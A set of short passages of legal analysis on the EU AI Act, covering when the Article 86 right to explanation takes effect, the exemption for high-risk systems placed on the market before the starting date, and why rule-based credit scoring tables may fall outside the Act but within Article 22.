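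Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, because the amended Article 113 sets that as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The Act already lists the uses concerned, though, so the right could also be read as applying from August 2026. No court seems to have settled the point.

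Under the European Union's amendment, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that predates the starting date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14, unless the system is meant for public authorities. Cuatrecasas adds that the maker may keep selling copies of the same model.

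The Act also does not cover every program that the French rule was written for. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If a lender's staff drew up a table of points for age, sex and mother tongue, and the computer only added them up, the AI Act would probably not apply, but Article 22 would.
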